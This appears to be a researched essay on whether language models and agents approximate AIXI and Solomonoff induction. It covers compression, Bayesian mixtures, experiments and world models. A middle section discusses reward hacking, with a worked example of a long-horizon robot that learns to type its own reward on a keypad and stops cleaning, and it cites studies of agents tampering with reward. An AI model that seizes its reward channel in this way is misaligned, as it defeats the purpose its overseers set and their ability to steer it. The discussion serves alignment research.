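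An agent can also approximate AIXI in behaviour, by doing what AIXI would do in the same situation, whatever its internal workings. Self-AIXI, for example, is built differently from AIXI. It predicts its own future actions, then picks the action that is worth most if it goes on acting as predicted, so it never searches the whole tree of possible plans. Its estimates of what each action is worth still provably converge to AIXI's. MC-AIXI-CTW, by contrast, has AIXI's structure but behaves differently. After 100,000 cycles of Pac-Man, it still chose over a third of its actions at random, which AIXI never does.

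The table compares the structure of AIXI with that of four kinds of working system.

| | Hypotheses | Updating | Choice of action | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Every computable environment | Exact Bayesian reweighting after each percept | Full expectimax | The agent's whole life |
| MC-AIXI-CTW | All suffix trees up to a fixed depth | Exact Bayesian reweighting after each percept | Sampled tree search | A few cycles (four in Pac-Man) |
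| DreamerV3 | One network that predicts images and rewards | Gradient training on stored experience, plus a running memory | A trained policy, without search | 16 imagined steps, then a value estimate |
| MuZero | One network that predicts rewards, values and a policy | Gradient training on recorded play | Sampled tree search | The depth of the search, then a value estimate |
| Language-model agent | One network that predicts text | Gradient training, then frozen weights and adaptation in context | A trained policy, often after written reasoning | Usually one task |

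AIXI and MC-AIXI-CTW keep an explicit weight for each of many hypotheses, while the other three systems use one set of network parameters at a time. A single network can act like a mixture if its memory or context shifts its predictions as Bayes' rule would, which is the idea behind amortised inference. The first two columns are therefore not enough to determine how closely a language model's predictions resemble AIXI's.

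The differences in the last two columns are plainer. MuZero's search resembles expectimax, while a language-model agent usually writes its next command without a separate search. The horizons are also much shorter than a lifetime. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away, which is less than a minute of play in Minecraft, counts for about 5% of an immediate one.

### The view that they do approximate it

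Genewein and colleagues argue cautiously that current systems resemble AIXI. Agents like Self-AIXI suggest to them that a predictor could do most of what AIXI does. They also argue that training a large network to reduce log-loss could, in principle, make its predictions match those of Solomonoff induction. If both points are right, pretraining builds most of an AIXI-like agent, and developers can add planning to it.

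Compression links pretraining to Solomonoff induction. A model that gives the next token a probability of 1/8 can store that token in about 3 bits, because −log₂(1/8) = 3, and a second copy of the model can decode it. The total log-loss on a text is therefore very nearly the length of the compressed text. Solomonoff induction is the ideal compressor, within a constant, for any data that a program could generate. Pretraining on much of the internet trains a network to compress many kinds of text with limited computation. Genewein and colleagues therefore suggest viewing pretraining as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression, one that improves with scale.

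Approximating AIXI would then require adding planning to the predictor, which developers could do with search procedures and more computation when the system chooses an action. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far current agent software meets this ideal, and how far models trained with reinforcement learning have learned to make such decisions internally. They also list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning as practical weaknesses of today's models. These correspond to things AIXI does by definition: updating on every percept, remembering its whole history and planning to the end of its life.

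Another passage in the same report makes the planning gap look wider. Genewein and colleagues point out that, beyond toy problems, giving brute-force search more computation fails in almost every domain, including chess. Progress came from making search more efficient, for example with learned estimates of value. AIXI's equation contains no such shortcuts because AIXI doesn't need to save computation. A developer can therefore learn from the equation that a system should plan, but not much about how. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, from which an engineer can't immediately work out how to build a combustion engine.

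They call their own arguments neither complete nor conclusive, which seems right. They argue from what training could achieve in principle, given a sufficiently expressive network and a powerful enough optimiser. This gives a reason to think that no theoretical barrier prevents current methods from producing something like AIXI, but it doesn't show how far current systems are from it.

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) go further on prediction, arguing that evidence they call preliminary suggests frontier AI systems "roughly approximate" Solomonoff induction. They make a more modest claim about agents, that models such as AIXI can help researchers anticipate future capabilities and risks.

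AIXI Labs, a small London non-profit that studies AI safety, makes the boldest claim about agents. In its founding announcement, it wrote that "long-horizon continual RL agents converge towards some version of AIXI" as they grow more powerful. The claim is about the behaviour of continual agents, which keep learning for as long as they operate and are still uncommon. Most language-model agents train on separate tasks and then work with frozen weights, so the claim could be true of future agents while today's are still far from AIXI.

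The announcement also compares AIXI with the standard theory of reinforcement learning. Much of that theory assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake and try again, but an agent that erases the only copy of a database can't. AIXI Labs argues that a theory of safe agents has to deal with such traps, and that today's AI systems already look more like AIXI than like textbook reinforcement learning. In the discussion below the announcement, a member of the lab called language models the best known approximation of AIXI.

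The lab is open about its doubts. It says that the convergence claim needs to be more rigorous, and that it is unsure about both the path and the closeness of the convergence. Some of its open questions are about the agent:

- How should a theory describe an agent that is part of its environment and reasons about itself as it improves?
- How do limits on computation and model size affect a preference for simple hypotheses?

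The lab also asks how an ideal predictor should turn Solomonoff's weights, which need not add up to 1, into proper probabilities, and whether some other limit-computable predictor is better than Solomonoff induction. If one is, powerful agents might converge towards something other than AIXI. Cole Wyeth, the lab's founder, provisionally takes what the announcement calls a "modest stance" that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence. That could be true even if no real agent ever converges to AIXI.

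An agent can also grow more capable without behaving more like AIXI. AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, so an agent whose score rises towards the maximum approaches AIXI's score. But the score gives very little weight to any complicated environment. If the shortest program for our world has 1,000 bits, our world's weight is 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301). If returns lie between 0 and 1, an agent could do the worst possible thing in our world and lose no more than that from its score. This problem is smaller if researchers calculate the score only after the agent has seen enough data to rule out most other worlds, but even then, many different policies can earn nearly the same return.

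These sources are not independent. AIXI Labs lists Wyeth, Hutter and Aram Ebtekar as its core team. Wyeth and Hutter also contributed to the Google DeepMind report, and Ebtekar and Hutter wrote the paper on universal induction with Danica Sutherland. They know AIXI better than almost anyone, but that expertise has not guaranteed good forecasts about language models. According to a footnote to the announcement, Wyeth's earlier view of the limits of language models has not, overall, led to correct predictions, which is one reason he now thinks superintelligence may arrive quite soon.

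### The view that only the predictor resembles AIXI

Another view is that the comparison holds for prediction but not for action. In the informal version, a language model approximates time-limited Solomonoff induction on internet text, but it doesn't approximate AIXI, because AIXI also experiments, searches and decides. For example, a perfect predictor of human Go games from before 2014 would play like the humans in those games. To beat AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, it would have to search for better moves or learn from its own games.

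Suwandi doesn't argue for this view as such, but his theorems are the most exact support for it. He asks how well a plan made with a nearly ideal predictor will turn out. When returns lie between 0 and 1, the network's estimate of a policy's return differs from the ideal mixture's estimate by at most

*δ + √(c × η × ln 2 / 2)*

Here η is the network's extra log-loss on its training distribution, in bits, compared with the ideal mixture. The limit c is on how many times more often a situation occurs under the policy than in the training data, and δ is the probability that the policy exceeds that limit.

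With c = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.24 when η is 0.01 bits and about 0.07 when η is 0.0001 bits. If the remaining 5% consists of situations that never occur in the training data, no further improvement in log-loss can bring the bound below 0.05. An agent that plans with the network may also be drawn to those situations. Suwandi proves that neither term in the bound can be left out.

He also cites a 2025 result by Wyeth and Hutter that is relevant to models trained on whole transcripts. A universal predictor of both actions and percepts differs from AIXI's mixture, which predicts only percepts. Percept predictions extracted from the joint predictor do not necessarily keep the mixture's guarantees, so even a perfect Solomonoff inductor for transcripts might not be the right predictor for AIXI.

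Richard Sutton, the inventor of Dyna, holds a more severe position than this camp, though people sometimes place him in it. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that language models have neither a goal nor a model of what will happen in the world. He said that an agent that predicts an event and then observes the result has a ground truth to learn from, but a language model in a conversation has "no prediction about what the person will say in response". The host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that a language model will predict what a user might say next if you ask it to.

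Patel is right about the literal claim. Pretraining teaches a model to predict both commands and replies, and the simulator that Gao and colleagues trained predicted results well enough to help an agent choose. Sutton has a stronger point about learning from the outcome. An unexpected reply from a user can change what a deployed model writes for the rest of the conversation, but it doesn't change the model's weights. AIXI, by contrast, permanently reweights its hypotheses after every percept.

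Whether Sutton's claim about goals holds depends on which stage of training he means. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for things that happen in the world, while pretraining doesn't. Whether an agent trained with reinforcement learning then has reward as its goal is a separate question.

In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel suggested that the two stages differ less than Sutton thinks: "Imitation learning is just short horizon RL. The episode is a token long." This is partly correct mathematically. If a model earns a reward of 1 for producing the recorded token and 0 for any other, the average policy-gradient update points in the same direction as the log-loss update, multiplied by the probability the model already gave that token. At a probability of 0.1, the step is a tenth as large. But an episode of one token involves no planning, because the recorded text continues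 in the same way whatever the model chose. Patel's comparison makes pretraining a form of reinforcement learning with the shortest possible episode, at the opposite extreme from AIXI, whose episode lasts its whole life.

Sutton has since given language models some credit. *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview on the website of the investment firm Sequoia Capital, reports his view that they represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. AIXI Labs expects a similar kind of agent to converge towards AIXI, but Sutton and Javed start from a different premise. They hold that the world is massively more complex than any agent, so every model of it is a rough approximation that needs constant correction. AIXI's hypotheses, by contrast, already include the true environment.

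*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) disputes that language models resemble AIXI even in prediction. Shannon's theory of information deals with how often things occur, while Solomonoff's deals with the programs that could have produced them. For example, digit frequencies don't help compress the decimal expansion of π, but a short program can print it. If language models learn only frequencies, even elaborate ones, they don't approximate any part of AIXI.

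The predictor-only view fits a purely pretrained model well but a language-model agent less well, because reinforcement learning trains the agent to repeat actions that earned reward, and some agents simulate several actions before choosing one. Whether this amounts to planning in AIXI's sense depends on what the network has learned to do internally.

### The view that AIXI solves a different problem

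In the discussion below the AIXI Labs announcement, one critic found it plausible that researchers can define a series of long-horizon agents that converges to something like AIXI. But the critic saw little reason to believe that the AI systems people build, trained with popular methods, will converge to it as they improve.

The critic's reason is that reward in AIXI's equation is the quantity to maximise, whereas developers use reward as a signal that is supposed to produce some desired behaviour. The difference hardly matters in a simple computer game, where the agent is too weak to get reward except by playing well, but it matters a great deal once the agent can affect the source of its reward.

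Suppose an office owner types a reward of 1 on a keypad each day a robot cleans the office. The keypad accepts numbers up to 10. The robot gives probability 0.95 to the hypothesis that reward depends on a clean office, and 0.05 to the hypothesis that it depends on whatever someone types. Both hypotheses fit everything the robot has seen. Spending a day at the keypad instead of cleaning would earn the robot 10 if reward depends on the typing, and 0 if it depends on a clean office.

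A robot that cares only about today's reward cleans the office, because 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 is less than 1. A robot with 100 days left can try the keypad once and then do whatever pays. Its expected return is

*0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 99 = 144*

compared with 100 for cleaning every day. So the long-horizon robot tries the keypad, discovers that it works, and never cleans again. It has learned the truth about its reward, and the owner's signal no longer has the effect the owner wanted.

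*Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, which the critic cites, concludes that no way of assigning reward will reliably teach the desired behaviour to history-based learners that satisfy certain conditions, and that these learners end up hacking their reward. AIXI Labs and its critic can agree on that result, but they disagree about its relevance. The critic finds it unsurprising because these algorithms solve a problem in which reward never had to work as a signal. Developers do need reward to work, the critic argues, so they will choose methods for which it does.

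The critic thinks developers have already made that choice. They pretrain a model and then use reinforcement learning in short episodes, with a fairly secure reward channel. Short episodes are relatively easy to judge, and pretraining may make it easier to predict how the model will generalise from its rewards. The critic concedes that this method may not last, but expects any replacement will also have to solve the signalling problem.

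The keypad example gives this argument some support, since the one-day robot had no reason to experiment. But short episodes don't stop training from reinforcing a discovery made by chance. If a robot trained in one-day episodes happens to press the keypad during training and earns 10, the policy-gradient update will make it press the keypad more often.

The critic would start from an assistance game instead of AIXI's problem. In an assistance game, a machine tries to help a person without knowing exactly what the person wants, and learns about it from what the person does. The paper on reward also considers this setting and reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion. The critic objects that the paper oddly pairs an ideally powerful learner with a very crude signal from the human. People also know that their information about others reaches them through their eyes and ears, and they still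 learn what others want.

Researchers who work on AIXI recognize the point about signals. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes reward as "meant to express our satisfaction" with an agent. It adds the explicit condition that solving the intended task must earn more reward than anything else the agent could do, and the keypad breaks that condition. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) lists several ways such agents can go wrong, including badly specified rewards and agents tampering with their own reward, and suggests a remedy for each. AIXI Labs itself says the central problem is to teach an agent to act for people without letting it corrupt the teaching.

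The lab's other replies in the discussion narrow the disagreement further. The lab says it studies safety arguments for variants of AIXI so that it can apply them to systems based on language models. It doesn't plan to promote reinforcement learning that makes language models more like AIXI, and would if anything argue against it. This implies developers have some control over how AIXI-like their agents become. If so, convergence is a risk of certain training choices and is not inevitable for capable agents, which is close to the critic's position.

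The critic also said they would be persuaded by a series of agents trained over gradually longer horizons, starting with today's short episodes. Each agent would have to be better than the last at finding out and doing what people want, until one began to ignore the signal as AIXI would. This is a fair test because it starts with methods that developers use. An experiment that started with an agent designed to maximise reward over its lifetime would only confirm the mathematical claim, which the critic already accepts.

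### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four points:

- The predictor: whether training on log-loss moves a network towards Solomonoff induction, or only towards the statistics of its training text. Genewein and colleagues and the predictor-only camp are on the same side here.
- The inner world model: whether trained agents predict the consequences of their actions and use those predictions to choose. The predictor-only view depends on the answer being no, or not much.
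- The role of reward: whether training produces agents that aim at reward itself, as AIXI does, or agents with the habits and goals that reward happened to reinforce. AIXI Labs and its critic differ mainly on this.
- The soundness of AIXI as an ideal: whether a perfectly rational agent would be AIXI at all, given its dependence on a choice of universal machine and its inability to include itself in the world it models.

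## Does training on prediction approach Solomonoff induction?

Solomonoff induction predicts with every program at once, while a language model is a single network trained to reduce its log-loss on text. The argument that the language model approximates Solomonoff induction relies on two mathematical results. First, reducing log-loss is the same as improving compression. Second, the network with the lowest possible log-loss over many tasks predicts exactly as a Bayesian mixture of those tasks would. Researchers accept both results but disagree about how much of the second holds for a finite network trained by ordinary methods on text written mostly by people.

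### Prediction and compression

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. It represents a message as a range of numbers between 0 and 1. Each symbol narrows the range to a fraction of its current width equal to the probability the predictor gave that symbol. Suppose a predictor always gives a lever a 0.75 chance of paying, and the message is "pay, pay, miss". A payout keeps the lower three-quarters of the current range, and a miss keeps the upper quarter.

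| Symbol | Probability | Range afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.75 | 0 to 0.75 |
| Pay | 0.75 | 0 to 0.5625 |
| Miss | 0.25 | 0.4219 to 0.5625 |

The compressed message is a binary fraction that picks out part of the final range. Four bits, 1000, are enough here, because every binary fraction that starts 0.1000 lies between 0.5 and 0.5625. A receiver with the same predictor can retrace the ranges and recover the message.

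The final range has a width of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.14. The predictor's log-loss on the message is −log₂(0.14), or about 2.8 bits. With exact arithmetic, the code is less than two bits longer than the log-loss, however long the message is.

A compressor can also be used as a predictor. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) did this with the compression program gzip by measuring how much each possible next symbol lengthened the compressed file. If "u" adds 1 bit to the file and "x" adds 6, then "u" gets 2⁵, or 32, times the probability of "x". A compressor that could find the shortest program for any data would give essentially Solomonoff's predictions when used this way.

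### Why the best predictor is a mixture

Suppose a network trains on records from 1,000 levers. Half of them pay with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and the records don't show which are which. On average, 500 levers pay on the first pull, 400 of the good ones and 100 of the bad ones. Of those 500, 320 good levers and 20 bad ones pay again on the second pull. So 68% of the levers that pay on the first pull also pay on the second, and the network gets the lowest log-loss by predicting a second payout with probability 0.68 after seeing a first.

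Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The first payout raises the probability that the lever is good from 0.5 to 0.8, so the probability that the next pull pays out is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The network matches this prediction without any instruction to use Bayes' rule, because the prediction equals the frequency in the training data.

The general argument has the same form. Let ξ be the mixture of all the training tasks, each weighted by how often it appears. For any predictor ρ,

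*expected log-loss of ρ = H(ξ) + KL(ξ‖ρ)*

H(ξ), the entropy, is the log-loss that remains even for a perfect predictor. KL(ξ‖ρ) is the extra log-loss from using ρ instead of ξ. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two give the same predictions. Training ρ to the lowest possible log-loss therefore makes it match ξ. The trained model can then adapt to a new sequence with its weights frozen, which is called amortised inference.

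This conclusion has three conditions:

- The network must have enough capacity to represent the mixture's predictions.
- The optimisation must succeed, which also requires enough data.
- The training data must cover the task. An ideal network trained on the levers above would never settle on 0.5 for a lever that pays half the time. Its predictions would keep swinging between about 0.8 and about 0.2, because those are the only levers in its mixture.

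If the tasks were every computable source of data, and each source's weight halved for every extra bit in its program, the mixture would be Solomonoff induction. Nobody collects training text that way, but *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, which mostly reviews its authors' own work, argues that a huge and varied collection of code, mathematics and literature is a rough substitute.

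### Networks trained on random programs

The argument works well in small experiments where researchers can calculate the right answer. *Algorithmic Compression* describes a 2020 experiment in which networks trained on coin flips matched the exact Bayesian predictions for new coins, and their internal states corresponded to running counts of heads and tails. In a 2023 experiment where the coin's bias changed at unknown times, the networks closely matched the best possible algorithm and quickly discarded old evidence after a change.

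Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, went much further towards Solomonoff's full set of hypotheses. They began with data from randomly chosen suffix trees, for which context tree weighting, the predictor in MC-AIXI-CTW, is optimal. Their largest transformer matched its total log-loss on sequences of 256 bits, and the two made nearly the same predictions even on a single sequence. The transformer failed on sequences of 1,024 bits, four times as long as any in training. LSTMs, an older type of network with a running memory, did better. Context tree weighting works at any length, so the transformer matched the ideal predictor only under its training conditions.

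For the main experiment, the researchers generated random programs in BrainPhoque, a language with seven instructions, and trained networks to predict their output. Each program ran for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols. Each network trained on about 64 million sequences. Most random programs print something trivial, so the researchers favoured instructions that tend to follow one another in useful programs, which yielded 137 times as many interesting ones. They proved that changing the sampling in this way still gives a Solomonoff prior, but for a different universal machine, as long as every program keeps some chance of selection and a few other mild conditions hold.

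Larger networks predicted better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict, as the theory would suggest. It is hard to tell how close the networks came to Solomonoff induction, because nobody can compute its predictions. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead calculated an upper limit on its log-loss from the length of the program that generated each sequence, after removing redundant instructions. Every network's loss was below this limit. But the limit is loose because a much shorter program might print the same symbols, so a network could beat it and still predict much worse than Solomonoff induction.

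They also tested the trained networks on 15 algorithmic tasks that were not in the training data, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. They reported that the transformers did better than random guessing, but described the increase in accuracy as small. The networks had learned something general from random programs, though not enough to call them universal predictors. The networks were also tiny by current standards, with at most six layers in the transformers.

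### A text model that compresses images and speech

Language models are too large for an exact comparison with a Bayesian mixture, so Delétang and colleagues measured compression instead. They used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022 with 70 billion parameters, trained mainly on text. They gave it a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, split into pieces of 2,048 bytes. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, not counting the model itself.

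| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2, a stronger general compressor | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG, an image format | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, an audio format | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The paper's abstract gives even better results for Chinchilla than the table does, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, but the 2026 review uses the same figures as the table.

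Chinchilla's results on images and speech are surprising because training on text does not automatically help with other data. The small transformer compressed Wikipedia well but more than doubled the size of everything else. Chinchilla must have adapted to the images and recordings within each 2,048-byte piece. This is good evidence that large text models can predict more than text, but weaker evidence that training on prediction approaches Solomonoff induction, because much of the regularity in images and sound is local. A predictor that quickly learned that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar could compress an image without finding anything like the program that produced it.

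Chinchilla's compression results also look much better because they leave out the size of the model. Its parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so the model and the compressed data together are about 140 times as large as the original gigabyte. Chinchilla saves 0.147 gigabytes per gigabyte of Wikipedia compared with LZMA2, and at that rate it would have to compress about 950 gigabytes to make up for its own size. The count would be more favourable if the receiver trained an identical network while decoding the data, because the message would then include the short training program instead of the parameters. This is closer to how Solomonoff measures complexity, but it would require training the whole model again for every transmission.

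Later work looked for smaller models that compress data well even when their parameters count toward the compressed size. *Algorithmic Compression* reports that in 2025, Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues did this with networks of up to 20 million parameters, which beat standard compressors on a gigabyte of data. These networks only did well on the kinds of data they had trained on. One trained on text and images could compress images from a new source but not speech. The ability to handle a new kind of data therefore seems to appear somewhere between 20 million and a few billion parameters, but the larger models also had more varied training data, and nobody has yet established whether size or variety matters more.

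### A test that Bayesian predictors should pass

A Bayesian who knows that the order of some data is irrelevant can't learn anything from imagining more of it. Before any pulls of one of the levers above, the predictor gives the first pull a 0.5 chance of paying. If it imagines a payout, its next prediction is 0.68, and if it imagines a miss, its next prediction is 0.32. Each outcome has probability 0.5, so the average prediction for the second pull is still 0.5. The same holds for the hundredth pull. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

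Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models have this property. They gave models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a list of random results, had them continue it many times, and measured whether the continuations drifted.

- With 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more. The main exception was GPT-4. When they generated 100 more, failures were more frequent.
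- With 100 numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed over the next 50 numbers, and GPT-3.5 departed from the Bayesian predictions in other versions of the test.
- With written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed.

Falck and colleagues also found that the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with extra data than it would under Bayesian inference. They conclude that the way language models learn from their context is not Bayesian.

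Any approximation would produce some of these failures, because small errors compound over a long continuation. Falck and colleagues make this point, and kept most of their continuations short for that reason. The failures on the bell curve are harder to explain this way, because they were large and appeared in fairly short continuations.

The test is also imperfect evidence about Solomonoff induction because the models had to infer that order was irrelevant. Many lists on the internet have a trend or change halfway, so an ideal predictor of internet text could also assign some probability to drift, though it should assign very little after 50 or 100 random-looking results. The results are good evidence that those models were poor at Bayesian inference, but they don't rule out that the models roughly approximated some broader mixture. GPT-3 did better on the coins than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4,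 and Falck and colleagues suggest that further training to follow instructions may be the reason. If so, the test should use models that have only had pretraining.

### Text models on the output of random programs

A more direct test is to give a text model the kind of sequence that Solomonoff induction is designed for. In 2025, a researcher who was sympathetic to the comparison but had seen no convincing evidence for it spent a week trying to falsify it. The test used 10,000 binary sequences that an adapted version of Grau-Moya and colleagues' generator produced from random programs. It compared OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models, which were trained only on text, with context tree weighting and a transformer trained on program output.

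The GPT-2 models easily beat context tree weighting, even though context tree weighting had already learned from 10,000 similar sequences. The specially trained transformer did best, by a small margin. It had about a tenth of the training that Grau-Moya and colleagues gave theirs, so the small margin may reflect the transformer's limited training more than GPT-2's ability.

This counts against the idea that text models learn only the statistics of text. But random programs mostly print simple, repetitive sequences, and a model can also learn to continue repeated patterns from text. The larger GPT-2 models did not consistently outperform the smaller ones, except perhaps slightly on long sequences. If better text prediction brings a model closer to Solomonoff induction, the larger models should have done better on these sequences too.

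### When training misses the simple solution

The mixture argument assumes that training finds the best network. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where it did not. The objectives in the paper add the length of a description of the network to the length of the compressed data. For example, a network that takes 1,000 bits to describe and compresses the data to 5,000 bits would score better than one that takes 4,000 bits to describe and compresses the same data to 3,000. Ordinary log-loss counts only the length of the compressed data, so the second network would score better under it.

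Shaw and colleagues proved that some objectives of this kind are asymptotically optimal for transformers. As the network is allowed more resources, the network with the best score compresses any dataset as well as possible, to within a constant. They built a version that standard methods can train and tested it on an algorithmic task. The objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find it.

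This is one small task with an unusual objective, so it doesn't prove that pretraining misses simple solutions in general. But it does weaken the argument from what training could achieve in principle, because a network that represents the right program can exist and have the best score without training ever reaching it. Ordinary pretraining also starts from random weights, and its objective has no explicit preference for simple networks. Pretraining may still favour them implicitly, since Grau-Moya and colleagues cite evidence that randomly initialised networks tend to compute simple functions.

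### How much an approximation preserves

*Algorithmic Compression* replies to Falck and colleagues that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only at the optimum. Real networks have limited capacity, data and training, so some deviation is inevitable, and the review describes the gap as still large. This reply is fair, but it raises the question of whether a predictor with nearly ideal log-loss keeps the advantages of the ideal one.

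Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show that it keeps them on average but can lose them in individual cases. Suppose a network's total log-loss exceeds the ideal mixture's by at most η bits, averaged over the training distribution. In an environment to which the mixture gives weight *w*, the network's total squared error is at most

*1.10 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)*

The ideal mixture has only a term like the first one, which is Solomonoff's error bound. The second term is the error added by approximation, which grows exponentially with the length of the environment's shortest program. The table uses η = 0.01 and a weight that halves with each additional bit of program length.

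| Shortest program | Limit on the ideal predictor's error | Limit on the approximation's error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 7 | 22 |
| 20 bits | 14 | 11,500 |
| 30 bits | 21 | 11.8 million |

Thirty bits is less than four characters of text. An η of 0.01 is also very generous, because η is the excess over an entire sequence rather than per symbol.

Li and Teng prove that for infinitely many environments the error can be as large as these limits allow, up to a constant factor. The proof uses openings that are rare in the training data. Suppose a certain opening appears once in a million training sequences, and after it the network gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next 10,000 bits. Each of those predictions adds at most one bit of extra log-loss, so the average is at most 10,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.01 bits per sequence, too little to noticeably affect the training loss. But in an environment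 that always starts with that opening and then follows a simple rule, the network would make 10,000 useless predictions in a row.

In the average case, by contrast, where test environments appear as often as they did in training, the expected extra squared error is at most η × ln 2, or about 0.007 in this example. A model can therefore do very well on a broad benchmark and still fail completely on a rare task. Developers can protect a task they care about by adding examples of it to the training data. If 1% of the training data comes from a family of tasks, the approximation term for that family is proportional to η/0.01, however rare those tasks were before.

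Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, which they then checked, and the preprint only appeared in October 2026. The theorem's worst case is also a network constructed to fail. Real networks use the same weights for rare and common sequences, so they often predict rare ones better than the theorem guarantees. But Solomonoff induction is interesting mainly because its guarantee covers every computable environment, and low log-loss alone does not give a network that guarantee. It is therefore reasonable to describe a language model as "an approximation to Solomonoff induction" on data like its training data, but misleading on data very unlike it.

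### The prior that training produces

The prior probabilities a trained network assigns to hypotheses depend on its training data. Solomonoff's prior favours sequences that a short program can produce, whereas pretraining favours what people often write. For example, a Shakespearean sonnet appears many times in the data even though it takes a long program to produce, while a sequence that follows an odd but very short rule may never appear.

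Defenders of the comparison can answer that a prior favouring human writing only reflects a different choice of universal machine. For example, sonnets have short programs in a language with a one-word command for "sonnet". Grau-Moya and colleagues' result about non-uniform sampling gives this answer some support, but it requires every program to have a nonzero probability of being sampled, and no finite collection of text guarantees that. Changing machines can also increase the approximation term in Li and Teng's bound. If two machines' program lengths differ by up to *c* bits, the term grows by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about a million when *c* is 10. A prior that favours human writing helps people who want a useful assistant, but it makes the model less universal.

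Limited computation changes the prior again. Solomonoff's prior gives two 100-bit programs the same weight even if one takes a second to print its next symbol and the other takes a century. A transformer does a fixed amount of work for each token, so it can't imitate a program that needs much more. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that imitating a program of *s* steps could require a network with *s* layers, although shortcuts exist for some simple machines. A network that can't calculate the digits of π in one pass has to treat the later digits as random unless it has memorised them.

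In effect, the network's prior favours programs that are common in its data and fast to run. Written reasoning relaxes the limit on running time, because each token gives the model another forward pass. A model that writes out a long calculation before answering can therefore use slower programs than if it answered immediately. The context window is still limited, and the model may still fail on sequences longer than those in training.

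### What would count against the claim

If every failure counts as an approximation gap, no experiment can refute the claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. The claim has content only if it predicts where the gaps are and how they change. It should predict that as a model's log-loss on varied text falls, the model also gets better at predicting unfamiliar sequences generated by short, fast programs. If those predictions stayed the same or got worse over a wide range of model sizes, that would count against the claim. The GPT-2 result is a small example of this, but the models are old and the test was quick. If the claim is right, the drift that Falck and colleagues measured should also shrink in larger models that have only been pretrained.

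Another test could distinguish Solomonoff's account from one based on frequencies. Researchers could build one set of sequences with short programs but unfamiliar patterns of symbols, and another with long programs but familiar patterns. They would give a model a long stretch of each sequence and then measure its extra log-loss compared with the true source. A model that approximates Solomonoff induction should adapt faster to the first set, provided the programs in that set are fast enough for the network to follow. If models of every size adapted faster to the second set, familiarity would explain their predictions better than program length does.

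## Do trained agents contain a world model and plan with it?

AIXI plans with a world model, but most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, as Kim and Lee (2026) note in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. The policy-gradient methods that developers use on language models are also model-free, so this difference seems to be a strong objection to comparing current agents with AIXI.

The objection fails if model-free training produces a world model inside the policy network without anyone designing one. It is also much weaker if an agent can match AIXI's performance without a world model. Theorists have results on both possibilities, and experimenters have looked inside trained networks for signs of a world model.

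### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

An agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, no matter how its developers trained it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves this by giving a procedure that recovers the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and rules that never change. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. It is given a goal, such as reaching a certain state at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of *n* sub-goals, where *n* is called the goal's depth. Goals can offer alternatives too. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and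 report the fault.

The agent must achieve every goal up to depth *n* with probability at least (1 − δ) × *p*, where *p* is the best possible agent's probability of achieving that goal and δ is the agent's failure rate, which is the same for all these goals. With δ = 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 72% of the time at a goal that the best agent achieves 80% of the time.

Suppose a lever pays with probability 0.7, and a researcher wants to find this number by studying the agent. The researcher gives the agent a goal with two alternatives: pull the lever ten times and get at most *r* payouts, or pull it ten times and get more than *r*. If the alternatives begin with different actions, the agent's first action shows which one it is pursuing.

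| r | Chance of at most r payouts | Chance of more than r payouts | Better alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

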